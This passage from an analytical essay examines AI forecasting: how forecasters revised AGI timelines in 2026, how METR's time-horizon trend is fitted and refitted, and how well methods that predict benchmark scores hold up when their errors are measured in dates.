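Lifland's earlier moves are harder to defend. In 2021 he gave AGI a little more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He raised this to about 20% in July 2022, and his mid-2024 median of 2035 implies at least 50%. A coherent forecaster who starts near 10% should reach 50% at most about one time in five. Either progress over those three years was surprising enough to explain the rise, or his 2021 probability was too low given what he already knew. He explained the mid-2024 change by saying he had spent time with people who expected AGI sooner. This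 favours the second reading, because those people had been making their case for years. One forecaster's probabilities can't settle which reading is right, and the similar shift to earlier dates on Metaculus adds little evidence because the crowd was responding to the same advances.

The shared revision of November 2026 drew objections from opposite sides. Mowshowitz thought people should have moved months before, but also worried that some now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was among those who had changed their dates, and now expected superintelligence by 2030. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first endorsed METR's findings, but decided within weeks that forecasters were moving too fast. METR's report concerned the automation of AI research and gave no evidence that an automated researcher would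 quickly lead to AI that beats experts in every other field, the step that people who expect AGI late usually consider the obstacle.

How much the report should change a forecaster's probability of AGI before 2028 depends on that second step. If the report raises the chance of an automated researcher in time from 20% to 60%, a forecaster who sees a 50% chance that AGI would then follow before 2028 should go from 10% to 30%. A forecaster who gives the second step only a 10% chance should go from 2% to 6%, and has no reason to join the others at 35% or more.

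Tadepalli also calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". He treats Google DeepMind's return to the frontier as evidence that help from AI matters less to progress than the METR report suggested. The longer record only partly supports a general bias towards earlier dates, because most of the revisions FutureSearch found in 2025 moved dates later. Those revisions were gradual, though. Kokotajlo took about a year to move his date three and a half years later, and most of that year's progress was public as it happened. By contrast, six forecasters changed their dates within days of a single report in November 2026.

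## The METR time-horizon trend fitted at successive dates

Several forecasters changed their AGI dates in 2026 because they revised their estimate of how fast METR's time horizon was doubling. METR publishes its measurements and its rules for fitting the trend, so an analyst can refit the trend as of a past date. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, whose own model uses the trend, considers METR's measure the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

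### How METR fits the trend

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which has two stages. The first gives each model a time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. The model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. If t is the length of a task, the model's chance of success is

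p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for p = 0.8 gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With β = 1, the 80% time horizon is a quarter of the 50% time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% time horizon of just over one hour, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

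The second stage fits a straight line through the leading models:

log₂ H = a + x/d,

where H is a model's time horizon, x is its release date and d is the doubling time. A straight line on this logarithmic scale means exponential growth in hours.

### From a doubling time to a date

If the record time horizon is H₀ at the origin o, the trend reaches a target H* on the date

t = o + d × log₂(H*/H₀).

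A common target is a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. In March 2025 the record was about one hour, so 7.4 doublings remained. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it reaches the target after 52 months, in mid-2029. If it doubles every four months, it gets there in late August 2027. By November 2026 the record was 27 hours, leaving 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trend reaches the target in about September 2027, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

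An error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings still to go. A one-month error moved the forecast date by 7.4 months in March 2025, but by 2.6 months in November 2026. If the measured record used as the starting value is twice the true value, the date is one doubling time too early, however distant the target. The growth rate therefore causes most of the uncertainty about distant targets, while the measurement of current models matters more for near ones.

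If the starting value is right and growth is steady, the lead-time ratio equals the assumed doubling time divided by the actual one. The time horizon grew from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months, doubling every 4.2 months on average. If that growth was steady, a forecast made in March 2025 with a seven-month doubling time has a ratio of about 1.7 for milestones of 8, 16 and 27 hours, so scoring all three would count the same error three times.

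### Faster growth or a shorter window?

The doubling time depends heavily on which models go into the fit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives six doubling times, one for each combination of three starting dates and two versions of the tasks. Ajeya Cotra's early-2026 figure comes from AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*, and the latest figure comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The last column applies the date formula to the record time horizon at each origin. It counts from the release of the model that held the record, except in the first and last rows, which count from METR's reports.

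| Published | Tasks | Models in the fit | Doubling time | Date of a working month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Version 1.0 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | Mid-2029 |
| August 2025, Greenblatt | Version 1.0 | Longer record | 210 days | February 2029 |
| August 2025, Greenblatt | Version 1.0 | 2024 only | 185 days | September 2028 |
| August 2025, Greenblatt | Version 1.0 | 2025 only | 135 days | November 2027 |
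| January 2026 | Version 1.0 | Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | August 2028 |
| January 2026 | Version 1.0 | Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | March 2028 |
| January 2026 | Version 1.0 | Since 2024 | 109 days | June 2027 |
| January 2026 | Version 1.1, with 1.0 for the oldest models | Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| January 2026 | Version 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | September 2027 |
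| January 2026 | Version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |
| Early 2026, Cotra | Version 1.1 | Current pace | 3.5 months | March 2027 |
| November 2026 | New, longer tasks | Current pace | 3.6 months | September 2027 |

The fall in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 between the two METR reports overstates how much progress sped up, because the first figure is an average over six years and the second is an estimate of the current pace. Fits to the whole record changed much less, from about seven months in March 2025 to 196 days, or 6.4 months, the following January. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is almost the same as the version 1.0 rate since 2024 and slower than the version 1.1 rate. These figures show no clear acceleration during 2026.

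They do suggest that growth sped up earlier. Later starting dates give faster growth in both versions, whereas a single straight line since 2019 would give the same slope from every starting date, apart from noise. *METR Time Horizons* describes growth rising from about threefold per year before 2024 to about tenfold per year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. The evidence was thin at first, because METR's original report based its faster 2024 rate on six data points.

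METR's study of Anthropic, which prompted the forecast revisions of November 2026, found a more recent acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, was twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. If the index and the logarithm of the time horizon rose together, METR's doubling time should also have halved. The published figures don't show this, but the change of tasks could hide it.

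The choice of fitting window affects the forecast more than ten months of new data. Moving the forecast origin from March 2025 to January 2026 made the date forecast from the whole record about a year earlier. At the January origin, with version 1.1, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 made the forecast date 17 months earlier.

### A small rolling-origin test

METR's January table has enough data for a small test of which window gives better forecasts. The milestone is a time horizon of 289 minutes, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (released 24 November 2025) reached on version 1.0 of the tasks. The forecast origins are the release dates of three earlier leading models.

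At each origin, the long-window trend is a line from GPT-4, which had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, to the model with the longest time horizon at that point. The short-window trend starts from GPT-4o, which had a time horizon of 9.2 minutes in May 2024. Lines through two points are cruder than METR's regression, but the arithmetic is easier to follow. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 56 minutes was 3.37 doublings above GPT-4's and came 713 days later, a rate of one doubling every 211 days. Reaching 289 minutes required 2.37 more doublings, which would take another 500 days at that rate.

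| Origin and record | Doublings to go | Forecast wait, long window | Forecast wait, short window | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 56 minutes | 2.37 | 500 days | 261 days | 273 days |
| 16 April 2025, o3, 94 minutes | 1.62 | 300 days | 163 days | 222 days |
| 7 August 2025, GPT-5, 138 minutes | 1.07 | 200 days | 123 days | 109 days |

The short window looks much better, with a typical error of a factor of 1.17, compared with 1.66 for the long window. Both figures come from averaging the logarithms of the lead-time ratios. An analyst might conclude that AI forecasts should rely on the last year or two of data.

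Repeating the test with version 1.1 reverses the result. The time horizons are 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, about 5 for GPT-4o, 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 121 for o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. The milestone becomes 320 minutes, which the same model reached on the same day.

| Origin | Ratio, long window, version 1.0 | Ratio, short window, version 1.0 | Ratio, long window, version 1.1 | Ratio, short window, version 1.1 |
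|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1.83 | 0.96 | 1.54 | 0.71 |
| April 2025 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| August 2025 | 1.84 | 1.13 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Typical error | 1.66 times | 1.17 times | 1.27 times | 1.90 times |

With version 1.1, the short-window fit puts the milestone far too early, while the long-window fit is fairly accurate. Version 1.1 did not exist in 2025, so only the version 1.0 columns resemble forecasts that someone could have made then. Anyone who ran this test on the current table would have chosen the wrong method for 2025, which is the kind of leakage that data vintages are meant to prevent.

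Even the version 1.0 test is slightly too easy, because METR needs at least a week or two to evaluate a model, so a forecaster would not have known all the records on the release dates. All three forecasts also concern the same milestone, so they amount to little more than one observation and can't establish that short windows are better in general.

### What happened when the tasks changed

For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched testing software, but judged that this had a relatively small effect.

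The new tasks lowered the time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, but raised GPT-5's by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, the trend became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the trend now measures a slightly different quantity. It considers the change worthwhile because the larger set gives tighter estimates. The upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its central estimate to 2.3 times.

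Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, measured this stretching with the seven models that have time horizons in both versions. The comparison fits

log₂ H(version 1.1) = α + b × log₂ H(version 1.0).

If the slope b were 1, every time horizon would change by the same factor and the doubling time would stay the same. Costa estimated b at 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones.

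This slope accounts for most of the apparent speed-up between versions. Dividing the version 1.0 doubling times by 1.206 reduces 165 days to 137 and 109 days to 90, close to METR's version 1.1 figures of 131 and 89. The faster trend published in January 2026 therefore came mainly from new tasks, without any change in the models.

Seven models are too few to measure the stretching precisely. Removing any one of them leaves the slope between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single model causes the result. But Costa calculates that a comparison of this size would reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 models, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. To keep future versions comparable, METR needs access to old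 models as well as new ones.

The November 2026 tasks add a second break in the series, so the growth from one hour to 27 hours spans three sets of tasks. Part of that growth may again come from a stretched scale. If the latest set stretched the scale by another 20%, a doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to about 4.3 months on version 1.1. That would delay the forecast date for a one-working-month horizon by less than two months, because only 2.6 doublings remain.

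In Costa's audit of 62 AI systems, 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon measurements. The audit draws on 16 sources, but weighted by their share of the results, they are only as diverse as 1.85 equally large sources. Costa selected the systems and does not present them as a complete list, so the percentage describes the audit rather than all AI research. The concentration still matters for forecasters who treat METR's results as dozens of separate confirmations, because an error in METR's task lengths would affect all 52.

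### Uncertainty in each model's time horizon

By early 2026, the models METR was testing succeeded at most of the tasks, and the results had become sensitive to statistical choices. METR examined those choices in a research note published in March, after staff found that its software mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow. Correcting this lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

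The same note describes how fitting a logistic curve can lower a model's time horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When the researcher changed all its results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve makes a failure on an easy task extremely unlikely, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. The set has few very long tasks, so there is little data at the long end to correct this.

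| Change in the analysis | Effect on recent 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Different reasonable success curves | Down by as much as 35% |
| Private tasks only | Usually within 5–10%, but down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Capping all task lengths at eight hours | Down 10–15% |
| Correcting for noise in human task lengths | Perhaps down 30%, plausibly 0–60% |
| A different sample of tasks | Often a factor of two either way |

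Most of these changes shift the forecast dates only modestly. Lowering the starting value by 35% adds 0.6 doublings, or about two and a half months if each doubling takes four months. But an error that affects only the newest models also changes the slope of the trend. The fall for Claude Opus 4.6 on private tasks, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, has both effects. A line from GPT-4 to the higher figure has a doubling time of 138 days and reaches one working month in July 2027. Assuming GPT-4's result stays the same, a line to the lower figure has a doubling time of 153 days and reaches one working month in December 2027.

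Claude Opus 4.6 also looks less surprising on the private tasks alone. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, a corrected time horizon of about 4.9 hours. The two models were released 73 days apart, so a rise to 12 hours implies a doubling time of 57 days, while a rise to the private-task figure of 7 hours 11 minutes implies about 132 days, almost exactly the January trend. Most of the difference comes from METR's five public machine-learning tasks, on which the newer model did much better. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the high scores seem legitimate.

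Human task lengths are another source of noise. A METR researcher estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of staff guesses fall within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final trend. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

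That result makes sense because a proportional error in every task length shifts the trend line without changing its slope. With a 3.6-month doubling time, a 2.3-fold error moves any target date by about four months. The analysis could not check whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, the longest tasks would look too short compared with the others, and the slope would be wrong too.

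### Is every doubling equally difficult?

METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption. They analysed 26 AI models on METR's 228 version 1.1 tasks, using a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AI. One of their statistical models also gives each task its own difficulty and allows related tasks to be unusually hard or easy together.

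The conversion curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than the standard approach under a range of proper scoring rules. Their baseline was stronger than METR's original method because it used the same steepness for every model, and METR had found in its note that this simpler version predicted unseen groups of tasks best.

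The flat region is relevant to whether progress accelerated in 2024. On version 1.1, the leading time horizon passed through most of that region between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, rising from about 5 minutes to 60 and doubling about every 80 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, above the flat region, the doubling time was 113 days, close to METR's November figure of 3.6 months. The 89-day doubling time since 2024 mixes these two periods, so it probably exaggerates how fast longer time horizons will grow.

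Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. The first stage of the fit never uses release dates, so it does not force time horizons to grow exponentially. They question what an hour on METR's scale means, which leaves open whether doublings beyond 30 hours, where version 1.1 has no tasks, will be as difficult as earlier ones.

### Rival curves

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues compared the exponential trend with a straight line in hours and with a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted models released since 2019 much better than either. METR also rejects an S-shaped logistic trend because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. Fits to the early part of an S-curve are also unstable, since small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

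The lack of slowing so far is weak evidence against a ceiling. If time horizons followed a logistic trend with a ceiling of 150 hours, their growth rate at 27 hours would be only 18% below its initial value. A slowdown that small would be hard to see in METR's data, even though time horizons would never reach a working month.

More gradual changes also have little effect at first. The next table starts from a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, and the first doubling takes 3.6 months. It shows three cases, in which each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

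| Target | Each doubling 10% faster | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 8.7 months | 9.5 months | 10.3 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 17 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| Working century (200,000 hours) | 27 months | 46 months | 87 months |

The first curve goes to infinity within 36 months. The three curves reach a time horizon of one working month less than two months apart, a gap smaller than ordinary measurement error, so the date when AI reaches that horizon will hardly distinguish the first curve from the others.

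Past growth provides a rough check on the three curves. Extended backwards from 27 hours, the accelerating curve reaches one hour 23 months earlier, the constant curve 17 months earlier and the slowing curve 13 months earlier. The actual interval was 20 months, which favours the accelerating and constant curves about equally. This assumes that time horizons are comparable between the two sets of tasks.

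*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the tenfold annual pace to a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It argues that once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets, that share can't keep rising as fast. METR's figures to November 2026 don't show this slowdown.

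### Work outside the benchmark

Version 1.1 could not measure the strongest models of 2026 well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for longer tasks, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. It puts the time horizon of a preview version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or almost ten months of progress at the current pace.

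A refitted trend can also start too low because METR doesn't measure every model. METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent releases without time horizons.

METR also warns against treating the hours in its time horizons as ordinary working hours. Most tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The human times come from people new to the task, who work more slowly than someone familiar with the project. An average success rate of 50% can also hide large differences between tasks of similar length. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

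The November report included more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers and does not cover this kind of judgment.

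Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies. He estimated METR-style time horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the time horizon from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. One objection he addresses is that some real tasks are impossible. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would only just reach 80% success, so internal time horizons could look very short for reasons unrelated to task length.

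If Naam's factor of 33 is right and real-work time horizons grow at METR's current rate, a milestone defined by real work would come five doublings, or about a year and a half, after the same milestone on the benchmark. Naam also argues that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. If so, the delay would be much longer, but four months of data from one company is a very short period for estimating a growth rate.

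## Backtests of models that predict benchmark scores

METR's trend follows one measure based on one organisation's tasks. Other researchers try to predict AI's score on a particular test from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Most published checks of these methods report the error in the predicted score, which alone is little guide to the error in the predicted date.

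### Predicting scores from compute and capability

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) predicted benchmark scores from training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Owen fitted curves to smaller models from eleven families and extrapolated them to larger ones. For models with about ten times as much compute, the average error was 6 percentage points on the overall score for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 points on individual tasks. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average, so a milestone that depends on one narrow skill is harder to forecast than a broad score.

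Owen's test assumes that the compute is known. To forecast a date, someone would also have to predict when a developer will train a model with that much compute.

Pimpale and colleagues, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), compared six methods. Some go directly from compute or release date to a score. Others first predict a general measure of capability and then convert it into a score:

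C = a + b × t

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here t is the release date, C is capability and b is the rate at which capability rises. D is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and α sets the steepness of the S-shaped curve. Pimpale and colleagues measured capability in two ways. One was the first principal component, a weighted sum of scores on several tests, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The difference between two models' Elo ratings gives the expected share of wins.

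The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. The researchers sorted the models into four groups by release date. They fitted the methods to the oldest group and predicted later scores, then repeated this with the oldest two groups and the oldest three. The method that predicted scores via the principal component had the lowest error, and the one that used Elo had slightly higher error.

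That result is better evidence for the second equation than for the first. If an analyst already knows a later model's capability, the method only has to turn it into a score. A forecast made in 2025 for January 2026 must also predict the capability, and a good fit between capability and scores does not show that capability will keep rising at the same rate. The principal component also has an advantage because it is a combination of benchmark scores.

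Other studies of score prediction have the same gap. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) predicts 34 models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, from their scores on software tasks. Its test leaves out one laboratory at a time, so data from a model released in 2026 can be used to predict the score of one from 2024. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had language models predict scores from written descriptions of the tests. GPT-5 did best, with an average error of 14.7 points for 2023–2024 and 14.8 for 2025. If it had mainly been recalling published results, its error should have been smaller for the older ones.

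### A forecast for early 2026

Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo method to make dated forecasts for AI agents, which can run programs and take many steps to finish a task. They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with a simple agent, and took RE-Bench results from earlier work. On SWE-bench Verified, they forecast a success rate of 55% by early 2026 for general-purpose agents with little tuning, and 85% for agents that developers had worked hard to improve.

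The record at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the 85% forecast was about four points too high. The median forecast from AI Digest's respondents, who answered a month or two earlier, was seven points too high. Assuming no change from the December 2024 record of 62% would have given a forecast 19 points too low. The method therefore did well on this question, and slightly better than the respondents.

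The forecast looks worse when its error is measured in time. *The November Revolution*, a self-published history of AI, gives GPT-5's score in August 2025 as 74.9%. If scores continued along the S-shaped curve through 74.9% in August and 80.9% in December, they would reach 85% about four months later. Four months is a substantial part of the forecast's lead time, which was less than a year.

The 55% forecast still has not been scored, because the 80.9% result came from a different agent. A fair comparison would run the models of January 2026 on the tasks with the original simple agent. Cybench and RE-Bench have the same problem, since a better agent can raise a score without any change in the underlying model.

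### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability, so early models all score near zero on a hard one and recent models all score near 100% on an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It used the same S-shaped equation as above, but estimated every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and steepness together. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be compared through other models that were tested on both of their benchmarks.

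The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its steepness to 1. This puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a steepness of 4, GPT-5 should score 50%, and a model 0.55 units better should score 90%.

The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Repeatedly dropping random sets of benchmarks gave a median rate of 0.54, so the estimate does not depend heavily on any one benchmark. The fit uses no release dates, so it does not assume the roughly straight line that the results follow over time.

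Extending the line gave a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. To make this easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues related capability to METR's time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

They reported a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of 168 hours, because the formula gives almost 17 such weeks for a capability of 4.5, the rounded figure in the paper's appendix, and about 11 for 4.4. Seventeen such weeks is more than 2,800 hours, or about 70 ordinary working weeks. Reading them as working weeks would understate the forecast by a factor of four, equivalent to more than eight months of progress at the projected rate.

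The line that reaches 4.4 in October 2028 can be checked early. It passes 3.35 in November 2026, which corresponds to a time horizon of 39 hours. That month METR estimated a horizon of up to 27 hours, using new and harder tasks. The difference is about two months of progress, which is small given the change of tasks.

The interval for 2028 is probably too narrow, because it doesn't account for the choice of starting date. The main analysis uses models released since 2023. Including the sparser data from before then lowers the rate to 0.42 units a year and the 2028 forecast from 4.5 to 3.8. Under the formula, the lower forecast divides the time horizon by 13, to about 1.3 weeks, which is outside the published interval.

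Ho and colleagues tested their line on past data from only one forecast origin, September 2024. They chose it as a hard case because it came just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line slightly underestimated the following year's progress, and the version with older data did worse. A single hard case can't show how large the error typically is. Their test of the time-horizon formula is limited in a different way, because they held out a random 40% of models and so used newer models to help predict older ones.

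### Detecting an acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested how soon a forecaster could notice that progress has sped up. They created artificial data in which capability growth suddenly accelerates, then fitted a line with one bend. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was at least twice the slope before it. When noise was moderate and every model improved faster, they detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

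The method also reported an acceleration in 38% of artificial datasets that contained none, and in as many as 54% under some conditions. If a forecaster initially thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated, and the method never misses a real acceleration, a positive result raises that chance to only 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40%.

On the real data, the slope rose 1.95-fold, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, with the bend in April 2024. This is just below the threshold of two, so the rule, applied strictly, would not have detected an acceleration. Epoch AI estimated a 90% acceleration in the same month with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the same framework to updated data. The two estimates share most of their evidence, so neither independently confirms the other.

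### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a much fuller backtest. It covers the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and another built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, including a single straight line, a line with one possible bend, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and five curves that steepen over time.

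Epoch used an expanding window, starting with at least four or five data points. It measured errors for the next model and for models up to 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead, and chose in advance to use the six-month error as the main measure. It also checked whether the ranking was stable by removing single observations or short stretches of data and seeing whether another curve ranked first.

Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML, though that series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by rewarding correct ones. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well as the separate lines, so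 Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

The winning method also benefits from hindsight. Epoch's first origin for the ECI was June 2024, three months before the first reasoning models came out. A forecaster then had no second group of models to fit and no particular reason to expect one. The ECI test spans less than two years, so it contains fewer than four separate six-month periods.

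### Repeating the test with dates

Epoch measures its errors in scores, but its published data also allow a small test of dates. In Epoch AI's index data of 1 September 2026, the leading reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the leading models without reasoning. GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model to pass 160 points, on 23 April 2026. The table shows the dates two methods would have forecast for reaching that score, using an ordinary straight-line fit to the record-setting models available at each forecast origin.

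| Origin | One line since GPT-4 | Ratio | Score error | Reasoning models only | Ratio | Score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | October 2026 | 1.45 | −6.9 | February 2026 | 0.85 | +0.7 |
| 7 August 2025 | July 2026 | 1.35 | −4.8 | April 2026 | 0.98 | −1.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | June 2026 | 1.45 | −3.8 | May 2026 | 1.21 | −2.7 |

The ratio is the lead-time ratio, and the score error is the predicted score for 23 April 2026 minus GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7. The reasoning-only line's typical date error is a factor of 1.14, compared with 1.42 for the single line.

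The single line's score error falls by almost half from the first forecast origin to the last, but its ratio is the same at both. The forecasts therefore got closer in points only because less time remained.

The reasoning-only line did well, but in April 2025 it was based on only four models. The test also uses one milestone, a classification made afterwards, and scores as they stood in September 2026, which are subject to change. The index uses each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings (*Frontier Lag*, 2026), so a later evaluation can raise an old model's entry. A commercial index described in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) changed its scale at least five times without changing its name, and after one change the same models' scores were typically only 56% of their earlier values.

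Epoch's September data also include real forecasts, which give a 90% interval for the next record-setting model's score on each date up to 1 January 2027. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a score of 166 for a model that was not in the September data. The interval was 162 to 171 for early September and 164 to 174 for mid-November, so 166 falls inside it on any date between them. One success is weak evidence that the 90% intervals are calibrated. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also rose from 161 to 162 between the two versions of the data, a change equal to about 26 days of progress.

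Even an accurate forecast of the index wouldn't predict when AI can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of the index's top two models met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

### What an average score error hides

If a score follows the S-shaped curve, it rises fastest at 50% and slows towards both ends. With capability growing at b units a year, a small score error at score s corresponds to

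date error ≈ score error / (α × b × s × (1 − s)).

In the earlier example, the benchmark has a steepness of 4 and capability rises by 0.55 units a year, so the score goes from 10% to 90% in two years.

| Rise in score | Points | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 1 | 69 days |
| 40% to 50% | 10 | 67 days |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 135 days |
| 96% to 97% | 1 | 49 days |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 117 days |

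A one-point error near the bottom of the curve shifts the forecast date as much as a ten-point error in the middle, but averaging errors across benchmarks gives it only a tenth of the weight. A backtest can therefore report a low average error because many of its benchmarks had scores near zero or near the maximum, where no sensible forecast could miss by many points. Researchers can avoid this by reporting errors in capability units, which convert to dates at a constant rate, or by scoring the forecast dates directly.

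Near the top of the scale, the result also depends on the assumed ceiling. Some benchmarks contain faulty questions, so even a perfect model can't score 100%. If the true ceiling is 94%, a curve that assumes 100% will still give a date for reaching 95%, which no model can do. The data also rarely determine the shape of the curve. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted three growth curves to only seven record scores on MMLU. An S-shaped curve with four adjustable parameters fit best, but a differently shaped S-curve did almost as well on the study's measure of fit (25.9 against 26.1, where lower is better).

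At the bottom of the curve, the benchmark's difficulty is the unknown. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet. If the estimate is 0.2 units too high, the forecast date for a 50% score will be more than four months late, even if the capability trend is exactly right.

On a benchmark that regularly adds new questions, part of an apparent trend in AI may come from changes in the questions. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran rolling tests on 19 fixed models and 12 datasets whose questions carry dates, and found that the models' scores changed on newer questions. Predicting the next year's score from the latest year's score alone gave an average error about a third lower than predicting it from the average of all past scores.

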